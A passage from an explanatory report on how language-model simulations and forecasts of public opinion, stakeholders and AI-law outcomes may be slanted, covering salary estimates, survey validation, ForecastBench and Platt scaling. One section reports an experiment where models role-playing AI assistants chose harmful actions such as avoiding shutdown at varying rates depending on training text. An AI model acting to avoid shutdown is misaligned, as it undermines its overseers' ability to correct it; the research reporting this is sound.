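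In their second experiment, Trabelsi and colleagues compared the models' salary estimates with real salaries. They took 2,004 job records from the US Department of Labor, half of them for AI jobs, and matched each AI job with a non-AI job in the same occupation, state, industry and year and at the same pay level. The models overestimated salaries by 11.0% for the AI jobs and 3.5% for the others, a difference of 7.5 percentage points. In 495 of the pairs, the researchers also swapped the two job titles and left every other detail unchanged. The AI title raised the estimate by 10.2%, while the AI jobs in the pairs actually paid 2.7% more. The models therefore added about 7% more for the title than the records justified (1.102 / 1.027 ≈ 1.07).

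However, the records may understate what AI jobs pay, because they give the prevailing wage, which is the standard pay for an occupation, place and skill level. Employers may offer more. If companies pay AI staff well above the prevailing wage, part of the gap between the models' figures and the records reflects real pay.

A third experiment avoids this problem by having models estimate how many degrees and other qualifications each university or college programme awarded in a year. The models overestimated the numbers for AI programmes by 28% more than those for neighbouring programmes such as computer science and cybersecurity. General enthusiasm for computing can't explain this gap. But many AI programmes are new, and the true count was zero for a third of all programme records. Among programmes with a record for the previous year, the gap fell to 15% and was only just statistically significant.

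All 11 models erred in AI's favour on both salaries and qualifications. They came from nine developers in the United States, China and France, so a common cause seems more likely than one company promoting its own product. Trabelsi and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including enthusiastic training text, the models' instructions to act as AI assistants, and human raters' preference for ambitious answers, but they didn't test which of these matters.

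None of these experiments asked a model to role-play, so they are most relevant when the ministry uses the model as an analyst or forecaster, for example to estimate the wages at stake if licensing delays new AI projects. An overestimate would make the law look more expensive than it is.

The closest evidence that simulated people favour AI comes from the digital twins in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. The twins accepted hiring by algorithm more readily than their human counterparts and found targeted online advertising less intrusive. In several of the 19 studies, they treated technology as a safe tool under human control. They also thought better of other people, were more willing to pay taxes for healthcare, and were more favourable to government regulation of fees and surcharges. This looks as much like a general tendency to approve of things, or to give answers that sound good,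 as a special liking for technology. However, the twins rated ideas as less creative when told that they came from a human.

Twins were better than average at predicting which people would answer questions about technology more favourably. A simulation can therefore rank voters fairly well by their attitude to AI while overestimating how favourable they all are.

### A direct test of simulated attitudes

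The studies above either had the model answer as itself or covered AI as one subject among many. D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, tested silicon sampling specifically on attitudes to AI. They used data on non-retired people aged 18 to 65 from a spring 2024 European Union survey of all 27 member states. Four models worked from profiles that included occupation, trust in institutions and experience with AI at work.

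The answers form three indices, each scored from 1 to 4, where higher scores mean a more favourable view of AI. Each index includes answers from more than 10,000 people. The table gives signed errors, and a plus sign means the simulated public viewed AI more favourably than the real respondents did.

| Attitude | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4.1 mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
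| AI and digital technology in general | +0.07 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.18 |
| Effects of AI on working life | −0.07 | +0.07 | +0.15 | −0.42 |
| Particular uses of AI at work | −0.26 | −0.27 | −0.33 | −0.69 |

Neither prediction fits these results well. Three of the four models matched real Europeans' views of AI in general almost exactly, and their errors on its effects went in both directions. All four were biased in the same direction only in the last row, an index of attitudes to uses such as recruiting staff, monitoring them, assessing their performance and dismissing them automatically. The simulated Europeans disliked these uses more than real ones did, by 9% to 23% of the length of the scale.

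This seems to contradict the results from the twins, which showed too little concern about hiring by algorithm. The two studies used different models and questions and covered different continents, and any of these differences might explain the conflict. The European index also averages eight questions, so a model could be accurate about recruitment but far too negative about automatic dismissal.

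The negative slant may arise because people rarely write about software that monitors or fires workers except to complain about it. This would be a mild version of the first prediction, involving bad employers rather than killer robots. The profiles provide weak evidence for this explanation. Exposure to AI at work was the best predictor of real people's opinions about these uses, but only the fourth best for Claude's simulated people. The simulated workers may have relied too little on their own experience at work and too much on what people generally say about such systems.

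Most of the models are considerably newer than the survey answers they were meant to match. If Europeans have turned against AI since 2024, a model trained on recent text could look too negative when it is merely up to date. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 mini, the oldest of the four, was as far off as Claude. The European Commission published the survey results in 2025, so they may also have been in some models' training data, which could partly explain the good match on general attitudes.

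An accurate average can again hide errors about groups. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues found that all four models exaggerated the differences between people with more and less education on every index. For workplace uses, the simulated differences by education were 1.3 to 2.8 times the real ones, while those between age groups were about half the real ones. A ministry relying on these simulations could greatly overestimate how sharply AI divides its voters by education.

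None of these questions was about a law. Those about particular uses of AI at work come closest to a question about a licensing scheme because they are concrete, but someone who dislikes being monitored by software doesn't necessarily want the government to license the companies that train it.

### Stories about dangerous AI

The first prediction depends on stories about AI changing what a model does. Tice and colleagues showed in an experiment that such stories can have this effect. They trained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), on text that differed only in what it contained about AI. They then described situations to the models, told them they were AI assistants, and gave them a choice between a safe action and a harmful one that would, for example, help the AI avoid being shut down. The table shows how often each model chose the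 harmful action before any post-training.

| Training text | Situations covered by the added documents | Situations not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary writing about AI seems to make a model behave worse when it plays an AI, because removing that writing from the training text cut harmful choices by about a third or more. Adding more examples of AI behaving badly had little effect, and none in situations that the added documents did not cover. Adding examples of AI behaving well had a much larger effect, although in both cases the added documents made up only about 1% of the training text.

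After post-training, the model with the added bad examples chose harmful actions less often than the one trained on ordinary text. The model trained with the good examples also still did better. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, it chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. A ministry would use a post-trained model, so it can't assume that more frightening stories in the training text mean a more frightening simulation.

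These results concern only the model's own behaviour as an AI, which can differ from how it predicts people will react to one. In many stories the machine plots while the public suspects nothing, and a model that learned from them might simulate a dangerous AI together with a complacent population. Extending the doom prediction to simulated voters would require evidence that the same text makes them more fearful than real voters are.

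Researchers could test this without training new models, because Tice and colleagues have released theirs. They could give all four models descriptions of a sample of Americans and have them answer Pew's questions as those people. If frightening text in the training data makes simulated voters more fearful, the model trained on text with most discussion of AI removed should simulate a public less worried about AI than the one trained on ordinary text does. But these models are small, and may simulate people too poorly for the result to mean much.

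The findings apply more directly to an exercise in which a model plays an AI system. In the ministry's crisis, someone has stolen a powerful model, and an organiser might well ask a language model to decide what the stolen system does next, which is close to the task in the experiment. But the organiser would need some idea of how real AI systems behave in such a situation before calling the result biased.

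### How models estimate the risk of catastrophe

If training text had made models alarmist about AI, their estimates of catastrophic risk should reflect it. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. He compared their answers with those of 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question in an earlier survey.

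| | 241 models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Range of the middle 90% of answers | 3.5–15.8% | 0–70% |

The models' risk estimates are 5 points above the researchers' median but 6 points below their mean. A minority of very worried researchers raises the mean, so whether the models seem too pessimistic depends on which average is used. Neither average is known to be correct, because nobody knows the real risk.

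The difference in spread is much clearer. The researchers' answers varied five times as much as the models' did, and models released since March 2026 agree with one another more closely than older ones do. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating an average of what people have written, including published surveys of experts. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. If the ministry simulated a panel of ten AI experts this way, it might get ten answers of about 10%, whereas a real panel could include someone who thinks the danger is imaginary and someone who puts it at 50%. Giving the simulated experts different profiles might widen the range, but Kauk asked the models only for their own estimates.

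The typical estimate rose from 7% for the cheapest models to 13% for the most expensive, which are usually more capable. A ministry that upgraded its model halfway through a project could therefore see the simulated risk rise because of the upgrade alone.

The models' answers also agreed about the cause. Given four options, the models chose loss of control over AI in 88% of answers and competition between developers in 10%. They hardly ever chose deliberate misuse or failures within organisations, a category that included the ministry's own scenario, the theft of an AI system. Kauk's question was about the end of human control over the world, and a rogue AI is a more natural explanation for that than for a smaller accident. But if the preference carries over to smaller crises, a simulated adjudicator might have the stolen system escape from the thieves when the more pressing danger is what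 the thieves do with it.

### Are model-written AI futures too dark?

Apparently nobody has measured whether models write darker or brighter stories about AI's future than people do. The stories about AI and the news media by Barnett and colleagues can't settle this, because the project set out to study harms and so called for gloomy stories. When a model rewrote them, its prompt required a fictional narrative and forbade any analysis or conclusions.

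Evidence from other kinds of fiction suggests that models may avoid catastrophe. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) found that stories by gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, tended to preserve or restore the existing order and were very similar to one another. An adjudicator with the same tendency would let the ministry's crisis subside. However, the stories were not about AI and came from a single older model. A crisis exercise also starts with a conflict, which the model may simply continue.

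A fair comparison would give people and several models the same neutral opening, such as a company's announcement of a new AI system, and ask each for an account of the following year. Readers could then count the disasters in each account without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it.

### What either slant would do to a licensing law

Attitudes to AI affect support for regulating it. In a representative American survey from 2023, people who saw AI as riskier, or who trusted the government more, were more likely to favour both slowing AI development and banning some advanced systems (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*). People who trusted AI or the companies that make it were less likely to support these measures. A simulation should therefore underestimate support for the ministry's law if its simulated people view AI too favourably,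 and overestimate it if they are too fearful.

An invented example shows roughly how large the error could be. Suppose licensing is supported by 80% of people who expect AI to harm society, 60% of people with mixed or no views, and 40% of people who expect AI to do good. The first row below combines these rates with Pew's real figures on attitudes, and the other two rows use slanted figures.

| | Expect harm | Mixed or not sure | Expect good | Support for licensing |
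|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew's figures | 40% | 44% | 16% | 65% |
| Simulation too favourable to AI | 16% | 44% | 40% | 55% |
| Simulation too fearful of AI | 60% | 34% | 6% | 71% |

In the second row, 24% of the public has moved from expecting harm to expecting good, and support falls by 0.24 × (80 − 40), or about 10 points. The error in support is less than half the error in attitudes because many people who like AI still want it licensed.

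The favourable slant distorts the result more if simulated voters' views on the law follow too closely from their expectations about AI, as they tend to with stereotyped digital twins. Suppose 95% of the simulated people who expect harm support the law, but only 15% of those who expect good do. Overall support would be 67% with the attitudes Pew measured, which is close to the truth, but 48% with the favourable slant. The minister might then drop a law that nearly two thirds of voters want.

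Overstating trust in government could hide a simulation's bias in favor of AI. The digital twins were too positive about technology, which should lower support for licensing, and also too positive about one kind of government regulation, which might raise it. Among real Americans, 67% express little or no confidence that their government can regulate AI effectively. A simulation that overrated both AI and the regulator might predict the right level of support by luck, but it would fail when the ministry asked about something that depends on only one of them, such as whether voters would accept a larger budget for inspectors.

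The slant may also differ between the roles that the ministry gives the model. As an analyst, the model could exaggerate the threat that licensing poses to wages and jobs. As an adjudicator, it could portray the theft of an AI system as the AI's own attempt to seize power. The minister would then read that the law is both ruinously expensive and indispensable, and officials could not assume that the two exaggerations cancel out.

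## Asking for probabilities

A model that plays voters, companies or an adjudicator describes what might happen. The minister also needs to know how likely it is, for example how likely parliament is to pass the licensing law within a year. Models have improved quickly at such forecasts, and the best systems now do about as well as the best human forecasters. But most of the evidence for this comes from questions with plenty of data, news coverage or a betting price, and an unannounced law has none of these.

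### A likely-sounding story

Suppose the ministry's simulation ends with the leading AI company moving its training abroad. In the transcript, parliament passes the law, the regulator sets strict conditions, the company loses a court case, another country offers it cheap electricity, and the company leaves. If each step has an 80% chance once the previous ones have happened, the probability of the whole story is

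0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

A story can be improbable even when each of its steps is likely. If a story has five steps, and each has a 60% chance of happening given the earlier ones, the whole story has only an 8% chance of coming true. Readers tend to overlook this because each detail helps to explain the next and makes the account easier to picture. Added detail can therefore make a story more convincing, even though it can never make it more probable. Psychologists use the term "conjunction fallacy" for the mistake of rating two events together as more likely than one of them alone.

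The 33% applies only to this route. The company might also leave because of a merger or a tax change, so its overall chance of leaving is higher. Treating the steps as unrelated can cause another error, because a government determined enough to pass the law is also more likely to set strict conditions. Officials should estimate each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, then add the probability of other routes.

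Forecasting systems can reason this way. The Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking one for the probability that Americans will catch half as many colds by 2040. It answered 7%, reasoning that the science, timetable, public adoption and measurement would all have to work out. A second system gave 8.8%, and a skilled human forecaster gave 5–10%.

Models seldom commit the conjunction fallacy when a question tests it directly. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) found it in at most 10% of tests on five models. But when the evidence for or against an outcome grew stronger in steps, the same models' estimates failed to move steadily in the right direction in 27–47% of tests. This weakness could matter more in a crisis exercise, which adds evidence every round.

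Counting simulated stories doesn't produce a forecast either. The company might leave in 30 of 100 runs, but that figure depends on the prompt and the options in it, as the earlier experiments with goals and menus showed.

### How ForecastBench compares models with people

The main evidence on forecasting skill comes from ForecastBench, an ongoing test that compares models with superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts). Every two weeks it releases 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, such as whether a share price or a chess player's rating will have risen by a certain date. The other half are market questions, taken from websites where people bet on events or post forecasts.

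The test uses Brier scores, adjusted for difficulty because people and models have answered different questions. On market questions, it subtracts the squared error of the market price from the forecaster's squared error. If the market gave an event a 40% chance, a forecaster gave it 60%, and it happened, the adjusted score is (0.6 − 1)² − (0.4 − 1)² = 0.16 − 0.36 = −0.20. A negative score means the forecaster beat the market.

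The leaderboard converts these results into a Brier Index:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always predicts 50% scores 50. For market questions, the benchmark first adds the market's average error back to the adjusted score.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from Cassi AI, was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. A test of whether Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41, so chance alone could easily explain the difference. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were 0.14 to 0.16. Such a test can miss a real gap, so the institute described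 parity as "likely".

This happened sooner than the institute had expected. Some months earlier, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, had put superforecasters ahead by 0.017 Brier points, or about a year of LLM progress, and projected parity for November 2026.

A separate competition run by the forecasting website Metaculus supports the same conclusion. According to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, well within the range of chance. The professionals had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot when compared individually.

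### The dispute about parity

Later in July, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputed the claim. Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. It mainly objects that ForecastBench compares new models with human forecasts from July 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. In earlier research, teams did better than individuals. Good Judgment also considers many of the questions too easy to look up, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

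The Forecasting Research Institute had listed the old baseline among its caveats and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. The Metaculus results also weaken this objection, because they compare current bots with a current team of professionals.

Good Judgment also objects that models may be copying market prices. ForecastBench puts a recent market price in the prompt for each market question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. But GPT-4.5 is older than the systems in the July announcement, and independent agreement with an accurate market could also produce a high correlation. The superforecasters saw prices too, and one wrote that the current price of 36% seemed about right (Dominus, 2026, *The Copier Line*).

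Dominus measured how much information forecasters add to the market price, using 423,396 forecasts on market questions whose outcomes were known by August 2026. Of 527 forecasters, 442 scored significantly worse than the market. None was demonstrably better after Dominus corrected for the lucky results expected from 527 tests. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest, with average adjusted scores of −0.022 and −0.017.

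This comparison is slightly unfair to the forecasters, because the benchmark scores them against a price ten days newer than the one in the prompt. Dominus therefore also calculated the score a forecaster would get by submitting the older price, a Brier Index of about 70.9. Three quarters of the entries on the leaderboard scored no better than that, so most systems would improve by copying the price in the prompt. Cassi scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6, so the best systems may well match the best human forecasters.

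No market offers a price on an unannounced law, so the ministry has none to give a model. ForecastBench runs its own basic models with and without the market price. They typically scored 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, barely better than always answering 50%.

A model with a good search tool can forecast well without seeing market prices. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) tested a system from the investment firm Bridgewater on 64 open betting questions while blocking its access to prices. Its Brier score was 0.100 with news search and 0.361 without, compared with 0.111 for the market. On a larger set of questions about politics, economics and technology, however, the market was more accurate, scoring 0.111 to the system's 0.126. Search would help less with the licensing law, since journalists can't report on a draft they haven't seen.

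Studies disagree on whether model forecasts add information beyond the market price. Alur and colleagues got their best results on that larger set by combining their system's forecasts with market prices, giving the system a third of the weight. In *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), Vaticinus Research reaches the opposite conclusion from 25 rounds of ForecastBench.

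### How forecasting systems correct themselves

A single answer from a model is unreliable, so the best systems combine several. The AIA Forecaster runs ten copies of a model, each of which searches the news and writes its own forecast. Another copy, the supervisor, looks for disagreements among the ten, such as over a base rate, and runs further searches to settle them. The supervisor's forecast replaces the average of the ten only if the supervisor has high confidence in the change. Simply asking a model to read all ten forecasts and choose a final number worked worse than averaging, because the model gave too much weight to outliers.

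Averaging helps because of how Brier scores are calculated. Suppose two runs give the licensing law a 20% and a 60% chance of passing, and it passes. Their Brier scores are 0.64 and 0.16, which average 0.40, while the average forecast of 40% scores 0.36, and lower is better. If the law fails, the average forecast also beats the runs' average score by 0.04. This gain equals the variance of the forecasts, so averaging removes the error due to variation between runs but not any bias they share.

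*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, which keeps a running note with a probability, the evidence for and against, and open questions. It rewrites the note after each search, for up to ten steps, and averages five such runs. The note raised the Brier Index by 3 points with one Google model and 2 with another, but did not help OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

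One of Murphy's examples shows how averaging several runs can obscure a useful finding from one of them. The model was asked to forecast whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" by July 2025. In one run, the estimate started at 50%, dropped to 5% because renamings usually fail, and rose to 65% when the model found a presidential order. It ended at 28% after the model concluded that the site used fixed map images that take years to update. The name did not appear, but the average forecast was 57% because the other four runs missed the point about the map images.

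Despite its name, the system has the model revise its estimate directly, without applying Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability from new evidence. Murphy tried a version that did apply the rule, with a model rating how well each search result fitted either outcome. It scored at most 65.7, compared with 70.4 for the version without the rule.

### Platt scaling

After combining the forecasts, the AIA Forecaster adjusts the result with a formula called Platt scaling:

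logit(p′) = a × logit(p) + b, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the original probability and p′ is the corrected one. The logit turns a probability into a number that is 0 at 50%, positive above 50% and negative below. The system then converts the result back into a probability using p′ = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit(p′))).

Setting a above 1 moves forecasts away from 50%, which counters hedging, and setting it below 1 moves them towards 50%, which counters overconfidence. The value of b shifts all forecasts in the same direction, so a negative b counters a bias towards "yes" and a positive b counters a bias towards "no".

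| Original forecast | Against hedging (a = 1.73, b = 0) | Against a pull towards "yes" (a = 1, b = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 6% |
| 30% | 19% | 21% |
| 50% | 50% | 38% |
| 60% | 67% | 48% |
| 85% | 95% | 77% |

The AIA Forecaster uses the middle column's settings. On 498 ForecastBench questions, these settings improved its Brier score from 0.114 to 0.108, slightly better than the superforecasters' 0.111. Alur and colleagues took the value of a, the square root of 3, from earlier theoretical work to avoid tailoring it to the test. When they instead fitted the formula to a different set of questions, the score improved only to 0.110.

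Correcting for hedging moves a forecast further from 50%, which makes it worse if it started on the wrong side. If a model gave a typical AI bill in the US Congress a 15% chance of becoming law, the formula would lower that to about 5%, closer to the roughly 2.5% that do. But if it gave 40% to a bill backed by a government majority, the formula would lower that to 33%, although such bills usually pass.

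Newer models may not need the correction. Murphy found no clear overall gain from Platt scaling with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Cassi considers current models broadly well calibrated, so it doesn't use Platt scaling. Each time the ministry changed models, it would have to check whether a correction still helped.

### Which way the errors go

Alur and colleagues say that models hedge too much, and suspect that post-training is the cause. Their examples are not very convincing. In one, a model gave a 60% chance that a bond index would rise, but the index had historically risen in about 61% of months. In another, a model put the chance that a swimming record would survive the next month at 98%, then lowered it to 97% to be safe, but that month included the Paris Olympics, which were a reason to lower it.

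The improvement from Platt scaling is stronger evidence of hedging, but people seem to hedge too. The best value of *a* for the superforecasters' combined forecasts was 1.72, almost the same as the AIA Forecaster's. Combining forecasts may itself cause some of this caution, since an average can't be more extreme than the most extreme forecast in it.

Models may also be biased towards "yes". Cho and Koshiyama gave 16 models 60 invented situations, ten of them about policy, and asked separately for the probability of a good outcome and of the corresponding bad one. The two probabilities should add up to 100%. For 14 of the models, the average total was between 104% and 117%. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was 95% and 92%.

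Cho and Koshiyama call a model optimistic if its probabilities for a good outcome and the opposite bad outcome add up to more than 100%, and pessimistic if they add up to less. But the total would be the same if the two probabilities were swapped, so it can't show which kind of outcome a model favours. A total above 100% better fits a tendency to overestimate whichever outcome the question asks about. GPT-5.4-mini gave an average of about 57% to the good outcomes and 56% to the bad ones. If a model has this tendency, the ministry would get a higher estimate of the law's chance of passing by asking "Will the law pass?" than by asking "Will the law fail?" and subtracting the answer from 100%.

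The excess disappeared when the situation included a base rate, such as an acceptance rate of 25%, but a general warning about optimism had only a modest effect on the one model tested. Post-training seems to influence the direction, since it lowered the totals in all five pairs of Qwen models that Cho and Koshiyama compared and raised them in all four pairs of Llama models.

Other evidence suggests that the direction of the bias varies. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models strongly favour "yes" and others "no", and cites a study in which models leaned towards "no" in English. The tasks in both studies involved logic and text classification, not forecasting.

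News can also shift forecasts too much. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) tested four models on events from 2025, with and without news excerpts. Without news, one model correctly predicted that US tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June. After it was given headlines that such a rise was likely, it predicted that they would. The headlines reported a possibility, but a yes answer required the government to act before the deadline. A ministry might get the same kind of error if it gives its forecasting model a week of angry articles about licensing.

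News can also lead a model to mistake what a question is about. One model was asked when applications for an academic programme called MATS would open. It read news about the Mid-America Trucking Show, also abbreviated MATS, and answered about that instead.

### Differences between subjects

Karkar and Chopra used 25 questions on each of six subjects. The table shows the share of correct yes-or-no answers, averaged over the four models.

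| Subject | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Finance | 47% | 59% |

News improved accuracy on finance and sports questions but reduced it on technology, one of the two subjects closest to AI policy. These differences are imprecise because each subject had only 25 questions. A drop of 10 points in technology means two or three more wrong answers per model. High accuracy may reflect easy questions. In a set of 113 Metaculus questions that Murphy used, 88 had the answer "no", so a forecaster who always said no would have been right 78% of the time.

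Karkar and Chopra also report Brier scores, but some of them are inconsistent with the models' accuracy. GPT-4.1 got 88% of the geopolitics questions right but had a Brier score of 0.40. If it had given each of its answers a probability of at least 50%, each right answer would have scored at most 0.25 and each wrong one at most 1, so the average could not have exceeded 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34. The scoring may have treated a model's confidence in the answer "no" as the probability of "yes".

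None of these studies measures calibration on AI laws, and good calibration overall doesn't guarantee it. Suppose a system forecasts 100 events involving AI laws at 30% each, and 15 of them happen. It forecasts 100 other events at 15% each, and 30 of those happen. Its average forecast, 22.5%, matches the share of all 200 events that happen, but its forecasts for AI laws are twice as high as they should be.

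Grouping the forecasts by stated probability would reveal the problem here, because events given a 30% chance happen only half as often as they should. But suppose the system gives a probability of 30% for all 200 questions, and 15 of the AI-law events and 45 of the others happen. Then 60 of the 200 events happen, which is exactly 30%, and only checking the AI-law forecasts separately would reveal the bias.

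Ordinary Platt scaling can't fix this because it moves every 30% forecast by the same amount. Murphy also tested a version with an extra term for each source of questions, because the system tended to be overconfident on questions from the betting site Polymarket and underconfident on those from an economic database. A similar term for AI laws would have to be about −0.89 to turn 30% into 15%. To estimate it reliably, the ministry would need many AI laws with known outcomes, but few exist.

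### If the law passes

The minister's most important question may be conditional, such as whether AI investment will fall if the law passes. Suppose the forecaster gives a 30% chance of a fall if the law passes and 12% if it doesn't. If parliament passes the law, the ministry can eventually score the 30% forecast but never the 12% one, so it can't check the 18-point difference the minister cared about.

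Even two correct forecasts may not show what the law would cause. Imagine that a serious AI accident has a 20% chance of happening next year. After an accident, the law has an 80% chance of passing and investment a 50% chance of falling. Without one, these chances are 20% and 10%. The law itself has no effect on investment. The correct conditional forecasts are then:

- If the law passes: (0.16 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.1) / 0.32 = 30%
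- If the law fails: (0.04 × 0.5 + 0.64 × 0.1) / 0.68 ≈ 12%

The 0.16 in the first line is both the chance that an accident happens and the law passes (0.2 × 0.8) and the chance that no accident happens and the law passes (0.8 × 0.2). The law looks harmful only because accidents frighten investors and also make the law more likely to pass. A minister who took the 18 points as the effect of licensing would be wrong, even though both forecasts were perfect.

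Astral Codex Ten argues that betting markets can't avoid this problem, because no payout rule can express the causal question. A model has no money at stake, so the ministry can ask it what the law would cause if everything else stayed the same. That is a better question, but no outcome can show whether the model answered it correctly.

A forecasting record is even harder to build for unusual laws. If each bill has a 2.5% chance of passing, only about two or three of every 100 forecasts of what happens after passage could ever be scored. Astral Codex Ten also asked two systems about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, and they gave it 1% and 2.2%. The blog's author doubts that skill at ordinary questions carries over to one this unusual. He has a reason to hope for that, since his movement is campaigning for such a treaty, but no benchmark has yet shown that the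 skill carries over.

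## Testing a simulation for slants

A ministry can't rely on published studies to find the slant of its own simulation, because they used other models, prompts and questions. It has to run its own tests, and few builders of simulations test them well. Larooij and Törnberg (2026), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, reviewed 35 studies in which language-model agents interact to imitate human behaviour. In 15 of them, the only check was whether someone thought the results looked plausible, and in 22 this was the main check. Some studies had a language model judge the output, although models tend to rate their own writing more highly. One person classified the studies, so the counts may be slightly off.

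Larooij and Törnberg say a good test should measure what the simulation is meant to study, compare the simulation's results with data from real people, and repeat the runs. Studies often fail the first requirement, for example by checking whether simulated social media posts sound human when the question is how an algorithm changes what people share. The ministry would make the same mistake if it asked members of parliament whether a simulated debate sounds realistic when it wants to know how they will vote.

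### The order of work

1. Write down the suspected slant, its direction and the size that would matter, such as "simulated voters support licensing at least 5 points more than real ones".
2. Choose the reference outcomes.
3. Fix the prompts, the model version and the analysis, and store them with a date.
4. Run the simulation on many scenarios, several times each, and keep every answer, including unusable ones.
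5. Subtract the real value from each simulated value, keep the sign, and average the results.
6. Repeat everything with a model from another family.

The third step matters because small choices change the results. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) varied a few of the decisions involved in building a silicon sample and found that no combination was best in every respect. A set-up could reproduce one feature of the human data well and fail completely on another. Officials can still tune the prompt on last year's poll, as long as they test the simulation on data they didn't use for tuning.

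### A bank of real reactions to AI policy

Few polls cover particular AI laws, so votes on concrete proposals are especially useful for checking a simulation's results. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counted 41 local votes on data centers, which house the computers that run AI, in the US elections of 3 November 2026.

| | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Measures to limit or oppose data centers | 27 | 1 |
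| Measures to allow or support them | 0 | 13 |

Because some measures restricted data centers and others supported them, the results can distinguish two slants. A simulation biased towards "yes" would make voters look too hostile to data centers on the restrictive measures and too friendly on the supportive ones. A simulation that made voters too fond of technology would make them look too friendly on both. Always predicting "yes" gets 27 of the 41 results right, while always predicting the restrictive side gets 40 right.

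That second rule is so accurate that picking winners is a weak test of a simulation. The ministry should compare vote shares instead. In Harwood, North Dakota, the one exception, 105 of 430 voters (24%) supported stricter checks on large developments. In Monterey Park, California, 86% of the votes in an early count in June 2026 were for a permanent ban on data centers (Baustin, 2026, *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers*). A simulation that predicted 60% support for the restriction in both places would have signed errors of +36 and −26 points, which mostly cancel in the average.

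Someone also has to decide what each vote was about. *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that Harwood's mayor objects to treating the result as a simple referendum on data centers. The measure also covered other large projects, and would not have affected the data center that the town had already approved. The number of votes also depends on the counting rule. Fortune magazine counted 45, according to Political Wire's *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (2026). The ministry should decide how to classify and count votes before it sees the simulated results.

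The 41 votes are also not all independent, because four of them concerned plots of land in the same Ohio town. Most took place where people were already arguing about data centers, often over noise, water and electricity bills. The votes can test how well a model simulates local reactions to AI infrastructure, but they are only indirect evidence of how well it simulates reactions to a national licensing law.

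The response to an AI bill drafted by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is a useful case for testing simulated companies and campaigners. Politico published the draft on 16 October 2026, while Anthropic was circulating it in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill's terms. To block a model, the government would have to show in court an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. AI companies could pay the evaluators who check their models.

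The ministry could give these terms to its simulated actors without naming Anthropic and compare their reactions with the real ones. A simulation that assumes safety campaigners welcome any safety bill would get their reaction backwards. Campaigners attacked the draft as weaker than a bill already before Congress, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under current law. Anthropic didn't withdraw the draft, but within four days it promised to rewrite the wording that would override state laws. Its head of federal affairs, whom Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, said that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted in law.

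| Simulated job | Real reaction | What to record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey respondent | Pew's 2026 poll on AI | Share choosing each answer | Says little about particular laws |
| Voter | 41 votes on data centers | Share for the restrictive side | Local disputes, some in the same town |
| Stakeholder | Response to Anthropic's draft | Position, main reason, first action | One event, and angry critics get quoted most |
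| Forecaster | 558 AI bills in Congress | Became law or not | One country, and few became law |
| Adjudicator | None | A human adjudicator's account of the same turn | People may have slants too |

### Backtests and leakage

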